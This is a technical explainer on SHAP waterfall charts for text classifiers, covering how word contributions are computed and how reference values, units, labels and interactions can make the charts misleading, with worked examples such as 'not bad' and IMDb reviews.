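# Waterfall charts of word contributions for text classifiers: how they are built, how to read them, and where they mislead

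## What a waterfall chart of word contributions shows and how it is computed

A text classifier gives a piece of text a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam" for an email. A waterfall chart of word contributions shows how individual words or groups of words add up to one of those scores. It starts at a reference score, adds one horizontal bar for each word or group, and ends at the score the text received. Each bar represents a contribution, the signed amount that the word or group adds to the score. Bars point right for positive contributions and left for negative ones.

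Most of these charts show SHAP values. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods, with a Python package of the same name. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed it as a general way to explain the output of any prediction model. SHAP values estimate the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. The method is not specific to language. It needs a list of features, which are the units that will get bars, and a way to score the text as if any of them were absent. A feature can be a word, a token (the word or piece of a word that a language model reads as one unit), a group of tokens, or a column in a table of word counts. For a word-count model, "absent" usually means averaging over a sample of texts. For a language model, it usually means putting a placeholder in the word's position.

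### Scores and log-odds

The SHAP tutorial *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* runs a ready-made sentiment model on film reviews. For the first review, the model returns a probability of 0.924 for "positive" and 0.076 for "negative"; for the second, it returns 0.982 and 0.018. The two probabilities for each review sum to one.

Many classifiers add up evidence in log-odds and convert to probabilities only at the end. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of one half, +1 means about 0.73, and −2 means about 0.12. The two reviews above have log-odds of roughly 2.5 and 4.0, a gap of 1.5 that amounts to less than six percentage points. The same gap starting from zero would raise a review's probability from 50% to 82%. The number of percentage points a bar represents therefore depends on where it sits along the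 log-odds axis.

Waterfall charts can use either log-odds or probabilities. SHAP's documentation page, *waterfall plot*, uses a model that predicts from census data whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. Its axis is in log-odds because that is the package's default for this type of model. *An Interpretable Machine Learning Approach to Understanding the Relationships between Solar Flares* (2025) has a chart in probabilities, running from 0.726 to 0.9. The two kinds look alike apart from the numbers along the bottom.

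### A single decision

A waterfall chart covers one text. To describe the classifier as a whole, people usually average the contributions over many texts and rank the features by the result (a global ranking). This ranking can differ from the order of features in a waterfall chart. The solar-flare paper includes both kinds of plot for the same model and notes that the features appear in a different order in its waterfall charts than in the plots that cover the whole test set.

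A waterfall chart also covers only one prediction, so it can't show how a feature behaves across many. In the census example, the first chart on SHAP's page shows a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowering one person's predicted chance of a high income, which is odd. A scatter plot over many people partly explains this by showing that, in this model, small capital gains lower the predicted chance more than having no gain does. The plot doesn't show why the model learned this, and the page recommends looking more closely at the data and repeatedly training the model on resampled data. Similarly, a long bar for "slow" in one review doesn't show how the word would affect the prediction for another.

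### The parts of the chart

In SHAP's layout, the chart starts at the bottom with the base value, which is the score before any feature counts as present. This value is labeled E[f(X)], for the expected output, and is normally the model's average output over the background data, the sample of cases used as the reference. The final score, f(x), is at the top. Red bars raise the score and blue bars lower it.

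Every bar is relative to the base value, so it helps to read that value first. In *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022) sketch a chart for the sentence "Sorry! I wish that went better" with a base value of 0.5 and an output of 0.29, so the words together account for −0.21. According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, the calculation always needs a reference dataset to fill in absent features. A different reference would change the total and could change every bar.

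The software sorts the bars by absolute size, with the largest at the top, so a reader moving up from the base value sees the smallest contributions first. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, describes its own version the same way. The order of the bars does not show where the words stood in the text, or any order in which the classifier processed them.

When a text has more features than the chart can show, the chart combines the smallest contributions (in absolute value) into one row at the bottom. SHAP shows ten rows by default, including the combined one, so a chart for a 200-word review would show nine words and a row labelled "191 other features". The combined bar shows a net sum, so it can be short because every contribution in it is negligible or because many moderate contributions of opposite sign cancel. It can also be the longest bar in the chart, since 191 words at +0.02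 each add up to +3.82. The software still puts it at the bottom, and raising the row limit is the only way to see the individual contributions in it.

Each waterfall chart covers one output. With two labels, one chart is enough, because the chart for "negative" is the mirror image of the chart for "positive". With more labels, each feature has a separate contribution to each score, and *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) points out that a single row of bars cannot show them all. The usual solution is to pick one label and chart only the contributions to its score.

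### A six-word review

*Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a documentation page for the related Python package shapiq, works through the review "I really loved this amazing film". The classifier is a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained on film reviews from IMDb. Each of the six words is a feature, and a mask token replaces any word treated as absent. The page shows the result as a force plot, which lays the bars along a single line. The following waterfall uses the same numbers and reads from the bottom up.

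| Row | Contribution | Total after this bar |
|---|---|---|
| amazing | +0.156 | 0.472 |
| loved | +0.147 | 0.316 |
| really | +0.137 | 0.169 |
| i | +0.043 | 0.032 |
| this | −0.019 | −0.011 |
| film | +0.008 | 0.008 |
| base value | | 0 |

Three words account for 0.440 of the 0.472. Two of them are unsurprising, but the third, "really", has little sentiment of its own and still receives almost as much as "loved". The classifier may treat "really" as mildly positive wherever it appears, or the word may matter only because "loved" follows it, and the bar would be the same in either case.

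The values are in units of a sentiment score, not log-odds or probability. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024), which uses the same kind of model, gives the range of that score as −1 to 1. On that scale, 0.472 looks low for such an enthusiastic sentence. This is because the program scores the sentence with all six words masked and subtracts the result from everything else, which makes the base value zero. The page does not print the amount subtracted, but it can be worked out from the second example. "This movie was terrible and boring", also six words, comes out at −1.521, which is below the minimum for a raw score. With every word masked, the two sentences are the same six placeholders, so the program must have subtracted the same amount from both. That amount has to lie between 0.521 and 0.528 for both raw scores to fit between −1 and 1. The classifier therefore gave the enthusiastic review at least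 0.99 and the six placeholders about 0.52, so about half of the review's raw score was already present with every word masked.

The six contributions are also estimates. A six-word text has 64 subsets of words, and scoring all of them would have given exact values, but the program was limited to 50 evaluations. The method, KernelSHAP, scores a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the scores with one coefficient per word, giving the most weight to subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. Lundberg and Lee assign infinite weight to the empty subset and the full one, which forces the coefficients to add up to the difference between those two scores. The bars would therefore sum to 0.472 even if the individual bars were poor estimates. The page gives no error for the 0.009 gap between "amazing" and "loved", so a careful reader would not rank the two words on that basis.

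### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published the underlying idea in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. It is a way to divide a payoff among the players who earned it together, based on what every smaller group could have earned on its own. For a classifier, the players are the features, and a group's payoff is the score the text gets when only those features are present, minus the base value.

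Shapley's answer was to let the players arrive one at a time, record how much the payoff changes when each one arrives, and average over all possible orders of arrival. Written out for feature *i*:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *p* is their number, *S* runs over every group of features that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the payoff with only *S* present. The term in square brackets is the change in payoff when *i* joins *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

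The six words in the review can be added in 720 orders, and each word can join 32 possible groups of the others. Each group size carries the same total weight. For "amazing", one sixth of the weight goes to adding the word when the other five are masked, and one sixth to adding it when the other five are present, which is the same comparison as deleting it from the actual sentence. The rest goes to the group sizes in between. The bar is therefore an average over many texts that nobody wrote, including fragments such as "really film".

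The number of groups doubles with each extra feature. Twenty tokens already have over a million subsets, which is why charts for texts of ordinary length nearly always show estimates. (Some simple types of model allow exact shortcuts.)

The case for this average over others rests on a few properties. Mosca and colleagues list four:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole payoff.
- Symmetry: two features that change the score by the same amount in every context receive the same contribution.
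- Dummy: a feature that never changes the score receives zero.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions to those two.

Shapley's own list had three axioms, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* states that his formula is the only one that satisfies all three.

Lundberg and Lee restated this for prediction models, with three requirements. Local accuracy means that the base value plus the contributions equals the model's score. Missingness means that a feature missing from the original input gets a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's effect rises or stays the same in every context, the feature's contribution must not fall. They showed that Shapley values are the only explanations that meet all three requirements, among those that assign one number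 to each feature and add the numbers up.

The theorem in *A Unified Approach* proves uniqueness only for a given way of handling absent features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this choice, the function *v* in the formula, stays open. Two programs can compute correct Shapley values for the same text and classifier and still draw different charts if one masks absent words and the other deletes them. The properties also don't constrain how a bar's sign relates to the word's effect on its own or to the effect of removing it. The consequences appear even in a two-word text.

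### "Not bad", worked by hand

Suppose a classifier outputs the log-odds that a text is positive. The score is 0 when neither "not" nor "bad" is present. "Not" alone scores −0.5, because the word turns up in complaints, and "bad" alone scores −2. "Not bad" scores +1.

The two words can be added in either order. If "not" is added first, the score goes from 0 to −0.5, and adding "bad" then raises it to +1, a change of +1.5. If "bad" is added first, the score goes from 0 to −2, and adding "not" then raises it to +1, a change of +3.

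| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| "bad", then "not" | +3 | −2 |
| Average | +1.25 | −0.25 |

The contributions are +1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad", and they add up to +1 as they should. The chart has a long red bar for "not" and a short blue one for "bad".

On its own, "not" lowers the score, though someone who sees only this chart could easily conclude that the classifier treats it as a positive word. The blue bar for "bad" is more misleading. Deleting "bad" lowers the score from +1 to −0.5, even though the word's small negative contribution suggests that the text would score higher without it.

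The arithmetic is correct, and the bars look this way because the classifier responds to the two words as a pair. Their separate effects add up to −2.5, but together they score +1. The difference of 3.5 is the interaction, the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for. The Shapley formula divides it equally between the two words, so the bar for "not" is −0.5 + 1.75 = +1.25 and the bar for "bad" is −2 + 1.75 = −0.25. Because the chart has only one bar per word, it doesn't show how much of each bar comes from the interaction.

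The contributions also depend on whether the scores are in log-odds or probabilities. Converted to probabilities, the four scores are 0.50, 0.38, 0.12 and 0.73, and the same calculation gives +0.245 for "not" and −0.014 for "bad". The bar for "not" is now about 18 times as long as the bar for "bad", compared with 5 times in log-odds. If the pair had scored +1.2 instead of +1, "bad" would have received −0.15 in log-odds and about +0.005 in probability, so its bar would have a different colour on each scale. These differences arise because the conversion between the scales is curved, so an average on one scale does not convert to the average on the other. One therefore has to compute a probability chart from the scores rather than convert a log-odds chart bar by bar.

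### What the running totals are

The waterfall for "not bad" starts at 0, falls to −0.25 with the bar for "bad", and rises to +1 with the bar for "not". The middle point, −0.25, is not one of the four scores the classifier produced in this example (0, −0.5, −2 and +1).

In SHAP waterfalls generally, only the two end values come from the model. These are the final score and the base value, which is a score or an average of scores. The plotting function in shapiq, which its developers adapted from SHAP's own, receives a list of contributions and a base value. It sorts the contributions by absolute size, then starts from the final score and subtracts them one after another to find where each bar begins. It never calls the classifier. In the six-word review, the total just below the bar for "amazing" is 0.316. This is the sum of the other five contributions, not the score of the sentence without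 "amazing", and each of those contributions is an average over contexts, half of which included the word. To find the sentence's score without the word, one has to mask it and run the classifier.

The misreading is understandable, because it comes from the first figure in Lundberg and Lee's paper, which a SHAP waterfall closely resembles. In that figure, arrows lead from the base value to the final output, and the points between them are expected model outputs, given the features known so far. According to the caption, the figure shows a single ordering of the features, and SHAP values average over all orderings. The bars in a SHAP waterfall are those averages.

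The running totals can be trusted in one case, when the score is a plain sum of separate effects with no interactions. Each feature then changes the score by the same amount regardless of when it is added, so every order gives the same bars, and each running total matches the score that the corresponding set of features would receive. Some word-count classifiers work this way on the log-odds scale, but transformers, the type of network behind DistilBERT and other current language models, generally do not.

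### Break-down plots

An older chart of the same shape does have meaningful totals, because every bar begins and ends at an average of actual model outputs. Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, called it the break-down plot and built it for models of tabular data. The chart begins at the model's average output over the training data. The program then sets one feature to its value in the case being explained, for every row of the data, and averages the outputs again. The difference between the two averages is the first bar. The program keeps that feature fixed and repeats the step with each remaining feature until all are fixed and the average equals the model's prediction for that case.

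The drawback is that someone has to choose the order. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) show in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* how much the contributions can depend on that choice. They trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, then explained why it gave a two-year-old boy in second class a survival probability of 0.964. The contributions below are in percentage points.

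| Method | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-down: sex, class, age | −19 | −6.6 | +81.2 |
| Break-down: sex, age, class | −19 | +48 | +26.6 |
| SHAP | −9 | +24 | +41 |

Travelling second class lowers the boy's prediction in the first row but raises it strongly in the second. Both charts are correct. In the first, the program sets the class while age still varies over all passengers, most of them adults, for whom second class slightly lowers the forest's average prediction. In the second, the program has already set the age to two, and second class raises the prediction much more for a small child. Gosiewska and Biecek also prove that a feature's Shapley value is the average of its break-down bars over all possible orders. The SHAP row resolves the disagreement between the first two rows in this sense, but its intermediate totals no longer correspond to any group of passengers.

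"Not bad" has two break-down plots, one for each order in the calculation above. One runs 0, −0.5, +1 and the other 0, −2, +1, and every point in both is a score the classifier gave. Adding the words in reading order produces the first plot, where "bad" has a bar of +1.5 and so looks like praise. Staniak and Biecek let the program choose the order. In one variant, it picks at each step the feature that moves the average furthest. That puts "bad" first at −2 and "not" second at +3, which is probably how most people would explain the score. They concede that for a model with interactions any such list of separate amounts is an approximation, but defend their rule because its results are easier to interpret.

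Gosiewska and Biecek suggest two fixes. One is to sample many random orders and show, on top of each bar, how much the contribution varies between them. The range would run from −0.5 to +3 for "not" and from −2 to +1.5 for "bad", which shows that neither average means much alone. The other is to give a strongly interacting pair its own bar. Their program, iBreakDown, does this for the boy's age and class, with a joint bar of +53.5 points. Applying its rule by hand to the two-word example gives a single bar, "not bad", at +1.

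How often a chart needs such repairs is less certain. Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 5,600 predictions from 28 datasets and state that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables show interactions in little more than a third of explanations. Some of those are false detections, since they occur in models that cannot contain interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these to correlations in the data.

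## A film review scored by word counts

SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* explains a classifier that sorts IMDb film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier was trained on 20,000 labelled reviews and correctly labelled 85% of another 5,000, compared with the 51% it would have got right by always answering "positive". It has one weight per word and no interactions between words on the log-odds scale, so a reader can check any word's contribution with one subtraction and one multiplication. Its charts are still easy to misread, mostly because of the reference, the label or the unit.

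### TF-IDF values

A program called a vectorizer turns each review into the classifier's input, a row of numbers with one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. Here, the vocabulary is every word that occurs in at least ten training reviews. A blog post that repeats the example on the same data, *Sentiment Analysis by SHAP with Logistic Regression*, gives the vocabulary size as 16,416. Even a long review contains only a few hundred different words, so about 16,000 of the numbers in its row are zero.

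The rest are TF-IDF values, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. The vectorizer counts how often a word occurs in the review and multiplies the count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. In scikit-learn, the Python library behind the example, the default factor is

$$\ln\frac{1+n}{1+d}+1$$

where *n* is the number of training reviews and *d* is the number that contain the word. A word found in all 20,000 reviews has a factor of 1, a word found in half of them 1.7, and a word found in only ten 8.5. The vectorizer then divides every number in the row by the square root of the sum of their squares, which makes the squares add up to one. Long reviews therefore don't get larger values overall, but each word's value tends to be small. The first five non-zero values for the first test review, as the blog post prints them, lie between 0.019 and 0.145.

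These numbers don't record word order, so shuffling the words of a review would leave every bar in its chart unchanged. The first test review, which admires the film *Twelve Monkeys*, says that "the movie doesn't even go wrong there". The classifier receives a value for "wrong" but nothing that connects it to "doesn't". The second review is hostile and ends with "I didn't like the film at all", which adds to the value for "like".

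### The contribution of one word

*Reliable and Efficient Sentiment Analysis on IMDb with Logistic Regression* (2025) describes logistic regression as still a strong baseline for text classification with two labels. The model multiplies each word's value by the word's weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the TF-IDF value of word *j*, $\beta_j$ is its weight, and $\beta_0$ is a constant called the intercept. The result, $f(x)$, is in log-odds.

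To score a review with some features absent, SHAP replaces each absent feature's value with the average over the background data, written $\bar{x}_j$. If *S* is the set of features counted as present, the score is

$$\beta_0+\sum_{j\in S}\beta_j x_j+\sum_{j\notin S}\beta_j \bar{x}_j$$

When feature *i* joins *S*, the term $\beta_i x_i$ replaces $\beta_i\bar{x}_i$ and everything else stays the same. The score therefore changes by

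$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

The contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its value in this review and its average value. *S* does not appear in this formula, so every order of arrival gives the same amount, and so does the average over all orders. The program therefore doesn't need to sample subsets at random, even with 16,416 features. The base value is the score with every feature at its average, $\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j\bar{x}_j$.

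The formula applies to columns in a table, and changing a column is slightly different from editing a review. If a word whose value is 0.10 is deleted, the vectorizer divides the rest of the row by a smaller number, and all the other values rise by half a percent. That hardly matters in a long review, but in a text of two words with equal values of 0.71, deleting one raises the other to 1. The classifier would return the waterfall's running totals if given the corresponding rows of numbers, but there may be no text that produces those rows.

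The formula also assumes that the program fills in absent features without regard to the ones that are present. SHAP offers an alternative that takes correlations into account. Suppose "Bruce" and "Willis" always occur together with equal values, and the classifier gives "Bruce" a weight of zero. The formula above gives "Bruce" no bar, while the alternative splits the credit equally between the two names because each one's value predicts the other's. SHAP's documentation calls the first approach "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". The first is the better choice for a chart meant to show what the classifier uses, and this example follows it.

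### Words that are not in the review

Suppose "bad" has a weight of −3 and an average value of 0.04.

| Value of "bad" in the review | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (absent) | −3 × (0 − 0.04) | +0.12 |
| 0.03 | −3 × (0.03 − 0.04) | +0.03 |
| 0.10 | −3 × (0.10 − 0.04) | −0.18 |

A review that never uses "bad" gets a red bar for the word, because it contains less of it than the average review and so scores higher than it would with an average amount. The bar can be red even when the word appears in the review. In a very long review, for example, a single "bad" might have a value of only 0.03, which is below average.

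Common words are the most likely to have bars of the unexpected colour. In an older version of the example, "and" had the highest SHAP importance of any feature, and frequent use apparently pointed to a positive review. Nearly every review contains "and", so the colour of its bar depends on whether the reviewer used it more or less than average.

SHAP's page notes that words missing from a review, such as "bad" in the first one, are often just as important as the words in it. There is a good argument for showing the missing words. In this model, a review without "bad" scores 0.12 higher than it would with an average amount of the word, and the chart would not add up without these bars.

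The argument against showing bars for absent words is that a word's bar is identical in every review that lacks it. With $x_i=0$, the formula becomes $-\beta_i\bar{x}_i$, which doesn't depend on the review. In the contributions printed in the blog post, each of the first three and last three words in the vocabulary has the same value, to the last digit, in all six reviews displayed. A red bar beside "bad" can also suggest that the classifier takes the word as praise. The only clue that the bar reflects the word's absence is the feature's value, which SHAP's waterfall prints in gray before the name, as in "0 = bad".

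These bars are useful for comparing this review with an average one. A reader who wants to see which words in the text produced the score would do better with a reference in which every average is zero. Each contribution is then $\beta_i x_i$, so absent words get no bar and "bad" at 0.10 gets −0.30 instead of −0.18. SHAP lets the user supply these averages directly instead of a sample of texts. The chart still ends at the same score, but it starts from the intercept, which is the score for a text with no words from the classifier's vocabulary. This reference isn't ideal either, because the training data probably contained no empty reviews, so the classifier's score for one may mean little.

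### 16,407 other features

In a default waterfall for this classifier, the bottom row, labelled "16,407 other features", combines most of the words in the review with about 16,000 words that aren't in it.

The bars for absent words are usually tiny; the largest of the six repeated values in the blog post is 0.000085. But 16,000 bars of that length, all pointing the same way, would add about 1.4 to the log-odds, enough to raise a review's chance of being positive from 50% to 80%. In practice they partly cancel. Suppose the less important words in a review add up to −1.5 and the absent words to +1.4. A single bar combining them would be −0.1, which a reader would reasonably take for a rounding remainder, and it would hide the finding that much of the reviewer's language counted against the film.

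The user can split the row into one for the other words in the review and one for all the words not in it, by summing each group's contributions before plotting. Raising the row limit to 16,416 instead would not help. The sums are exact for this classifier because it has no interactions, so a group's contribution as a single feature equals the sum of its members' contributions. For a classifier with interactions, the two can differ.

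The penalty used in training also affects how many contributions this row combines. The current example uses an L2 penalty, which shrinks the weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. The older version used an L1 penalty, which typically sets many weights to zero. A word with zero weight has no bar in any review's chart, whether the word is present or absent, so an L1 model usually leaves far fewer contributions to combine.

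### An average taken from 100 reviews

The averages in the formula are less reliable than they look. The example passes all 20,000 training reviews to SHAP as background data, but SHAP's Independent masker, which fills in absent features, randomly samples 100 of them by default. SHAP's code for linear models, *_linear.py*, then computes both the averages and the base value from that sample.

A user noticed the effect when explaining a linear model of house prices and asked about it in the Stack Overflow question *SHAP values for linear model different from those calculated manually*. The contribution of a house's age was −0.460 when calculated by hand and −0.472 when calculated with the package. The person who answered traced the difference to the sample.

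For a common word, the error is noticeable but modest. If "bad" occurs in a quarter of reviews with a value of 0.16 in each, its true average is 0.04. An average over 100 random reviews has a standard error of about 0.007. Since the word's weight is −3, the standard error of its bar is three times as large, or about 0.02. The bar for an absent "bad" would typically fall between +0.10 and +0.14.

The estimated averages are worse for rare words. A word that occurs in only ten of the 20,000 reviews has about a one in twenty chance of appearing in the sample. If it doesn't appear, its estimated average is zero, and so is its bar in every review that lacks it. If it appears in one sampled review, the estimate is likely to be around twenty times too high. The combined row hides most of these errors.

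This is easy to fix for a linear model, because the calculation needs only the average of each column, which is quick to compute even for the full training set. CloseChoice (2024) proposed a change to SHAP, titled *improve transparency concerning background samples*, that would add a warning when a user's background data exceeds the limit, with instructions for raising it.

### Positive or negative

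SHAP's page contradicts itself about what the colours mean. Red marks positive SHAP values. According to one sentence, higher SHAP values mean that a review is more likely to be negative, but according to the next, red features increase the chance of a positive review.

According to SHAP's documentation, the dataset labels positive reviews True and negative ones False. With two labels, scikit-learn's logistic regression returns the log-odds of the one that sorts second, which here is True, so the score is the log-odds that a review is positive. The sentence about red features is therefore correct, and the one before it is wrong. A reader who relied on the wrong sentence would read every chart on the page backwards. The older version contains the same mistake.

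If the dataset had used True for negative reviews, the page's first sentence would have been the correct one. The weight of "bad" would be +3, an absent "bad" would contribute −0.12, and "bad" at 0.10 would contribute +0.18. Readers couldn't detect the change from the chart, because the waterfall marks its end point only as f(x) and doesn't name the label.

A reader can tell which label a chart explains by comparing f(x) with the classifier's probability for the same text. If the classifier gives a review a 90% chance of being positive, f(x) is about +2.2 in a log-odds chart for "positive" and −2.2 in one for "negative". The colour of a familiar word is a less reliable guide, since a word's weight can contradict its meaning.

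With more than two labels, evidence for one class is not necessarily evidence against all the others. An example from the software company Seldon uses logistic regression to sort wines into three classes. A higher "ash" value increases the odds of the first and third classes and decreases the odds of the second, so saying that ash "counts in favour" is meaningless without naming the class.

The chart can also mislead when there are three labels, because a word can raise one label's score while lowering that label's probability. Many classifiers of this kind turn scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the labels "praise", "complaint" and "question" have scores of 1, 0 and 0, so "praise" has a probability of 58%. A word then adds 1 to the score for "praise" and 3 to the score for "complaint". The new scores are 2, 3 and 0, and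 the probability of "praise" drops to 26%. The chart for "praise" still shows a red bar of +1 for the word.

### The same words in log-odds and in probability

Changing the label of a two-label classifier reverses the direction of the bars but keeps their lengths. Changing the unit can alter which word has the larger contribution. Suppose a review has log-odds of 3 without the words "clever", "slow" and "unwatchable", and adding them changes the log-odds by +2, −1.9 and −6 respectively. The words don't interact, so these changes are also their Shapley values in log-odds, and the contribution of "clever" is slightly larger in size than that of "slow".

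For Shapley values in probability, one converts the score of every possible combination first and does the averaging afterwards.

| Words present | Log-odds | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 3 | 0.953 |
| clever | 5 | 0.993 |
| slow | 1.1 | 0.750 |
| unwatchable | −3 | 0.047 |
| clever, slow | 3.1 | 0.957 |
| clever, unwatchable | −1 | 0.269 |
| slow, unwatchable | −4.9 | 0.007 |
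| all three | −2.9 | 0.052 |

Each word comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In the remaining third it comes second, half the time after one of the other words and half the time after the other. For "clever", the changes are +0.041 when it comes first, +0.207 after "slow", +0.222 after "unwatchable" and +0.045 when it comes last. Its contribution is

$$\frac{0.041+0.045}{3}+\frac{0.207+0.222}{6}\approx 0.100$$

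The same calculation for all three words gives:

| Word | Added first | Added second | Added last | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clever | +0.041 | +0.207 or +0.222 | +0.045 | +0.100 |
| slow | −0.202 | −0.036 or −0.040 | −0.217 | −0.152 |
| unwatchable | −0.905 | −0.724 or −0.743 | −0.905 | −0.848 |

The contribution of "slow" is now one and a half times that of "clever" in size, because a step in log-odds changes the probability most when the score is near zero. When "slow" comes first, it lowers the score from 3 to 1.1, and the probability falls by 20 percentage points. When "clever" comes first, it raises the score from 3 to 5, but the review is already almost certain to be positive, so the probability rises by only 4 points. "Clever" has large effects only when it comes second, and those cases carry less weight in total.

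SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* contains a more extreme reversal. Its invented model adds 1 to the log-odds if feature A is above 0 and 100 if feature B is above 1.5. The case being explained gets neither bonus. In a background sample of 500 random rows, just over half get the first bonus and 6% get the second. In log-odds, the contributions are −0.506 for A and −6.0 for B, so B's bar is about twelve times as long. In probability, they are −0.113 and −0.027, so A's bar is about four times as long. B's contribution is small in probability because few rows get the bonus of 100, and it can't push their probability past 1.

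Neither ranking is more correct. SHAP's page recommends log-odds for adding and subtracting evidence, and probability for someone who cares only about changes in percentage points. Going from 98% to 99.99% takes about 13 times as much evidence, measured in log-odds, as going from 50% to 60%, but is only a fifth as many percentage points. For this film-review classifier, log-odds are more practical because each bar is one weight times one difference and stays the same whatever else the reviewer wrote. In probability, the bar for "clever" depends on whether "unwatchable" is also in the review, even though the classifier treats the two words separately.

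### Scores below 0 and above 1

Many people first notice the unit when a chart ends at a number that can't be a probability. asstergi (2018), a GitHub user, reported this to SHAP's developers in *Output value in binary classification task is outside [0, 1] range*, a thread that grew to 40 comments. The model was trained with XGBoost, a library for models made of decision trees, and the charted numbers were log-odds. A Stack Overflow user asked a similar question in *Shap library for model explanation gives values outside range of 0 to 1*. The predicted probability was 0.82, but the chart showed 1.5, which is the same prediction in log-odds.

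A number between 0 and 1 on a chart can be either a probability or a log-odds value. Log-odds of 0.4, for instance, mean a probability of 60%. A chart in probability can also have running totals outside that range. In the three-word example, the waterfall starts at 0.953 and adds the smallest bar first, the +0.100 for "clever", which takes the running total to 1.052, above the maximum possible probability of 1. The next bar brings the total back into range, and the chart ends correctly at 0.052.

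The choice of program can determine the chart's unit without the user noticing. According to DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, documentation from a machine-learning software company, SHAP's PermutationExplainer gives values in the same unit as the prediction, while TreeExplainer and DeepExplainer give them in the unit used before conversion to probability. Two colleagues could therefore chart the same prediction and disagree about which feature matters most. To identify the unit, one can add all the bars to the base value. If the sum matches the predicted probability only after it is converted from log-odds, the chart is in log-odds.

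Some of SHAP's other plots convert the axis after calculating the contributions. One is the decision plot, in which a line moves sideways as it passes each feature. The notebook *SHAP Decision Plots* explains that the option `link='logit'` makes the plot display probabilities, though the contributions remain in log-odds. Adding the three words from the smallest contribution to the largest would take the line from 0.953 to 0.750, then to 0.957, and finally to 0.052. The steps are −0.202 for "slow", +0.207 for "clever" and −0.905 for "unwatchable". None of them equals the word's Shapley value in probability, because they are the changes for one particular order. In this order, "clever" moves the line slightly further than "slow" does, as in the log-odds chart.

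In a log-odds chart, the base value is an average of log-odds, which doesn't convert to the average probability. For example, two reviews with log-odds of 0 and 4 have an average of 2, which converts to 88%, but their probabilities are 50% and 98%, which average 74%. So a base value of 2 doesn't mean that 88% of the background reviews are positive. In *Shap explanation of XGBoost Classifier*, a question on the XGBoost forum, a user converted the base value to a probability and asked why it didn't match the average label in the training data.

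## Product reviews in which "problems" counts as praise

A bar can point in a surprising direction even when the reader has the right label and unit, because the classifier learned that direction from its training data. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) gives examples from classifiers of Amazon product reviews. The word "problems" counted towards a positive review, and in reviews of car products "fit" counted towards a negative one.

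### Why satisfied customers write "problems"

Qu and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for each of five product categories: car products, electronics, pet supplies, home and kitchen, and sports and outdoors. Each training set had 200,000 reviews, half positive (five stars) and half negative (one star). All five classifiers reached an F1 score of at least 0.90 on another 10,000 reviews. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

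Like the film-review classifier, these classifiers take one TF-IDF value per word and ignore word order. Qu and colleagues also removed stop words, which are very common words such as "the". They cite two Python libraries for this step, NLTK and scikit-learn, and the stop-word lists in both include "no" and "with". With either list, the classifier receives only "problems" from both "no problems" and "problems with".

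Most of the odd directions make sense in the context of the reviews. "Problems" counts as praise because positive reviews contain phrases such as "no more problems" and "without any problems". "Fit" counts as criticism because buyers of car parts mostly use the word when a part didn't fit, while satisfied buyers take fit for granted and rarely mention it. "Minutes" is positive in car reviews, because people write that a part took five minutes to install, but negative in pet reviews, because people write that a product didn't last five minutes.

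Like "bad" in the film-review charts, "fit" would get a small red bar in a review that doesn't contain it. That makes some sense here, since a review that doesn't mention fit is slightly more likely to be positive.

### A weight of +1.10

Suppose a training set has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and "problems" appears in 200 of them, as follows.

| Reviews containing "problems" | Positive | Negative | Log of the ratio |
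|---|---|---|---|
| in the phrase "no problems" | 120 | 5 | +3.18 |
| in any other phrase | 30 | 45 | −0.41 |
| all | 150 | 50 | +1.10 |

A simple classifier called naive Bayes takes its weights directly from such counts. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, explain, it treats the words as independent pieces of evidence and adds up their logarithms. Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, write the weight of word *j* as a log-count ratio:

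$$r_j=\ln\frac{p_j/\sum_k p_k}{q_j/\sum_k q_k}$$

Here $p_j$ is the number of positive reviews that contain the word, $q_j$ is the number of negative ones, and the sums run over the whole vocabulary. In practice, one adds a small constant to every count to avoid zeros. If the two sums are equal, the weight of "problems" is ln(150/50) = ln 3, or about +1.10. With no other evidence, a review containing "problems" then has a 75% chance of being positive, which matches the 150 out of 200 in the table.

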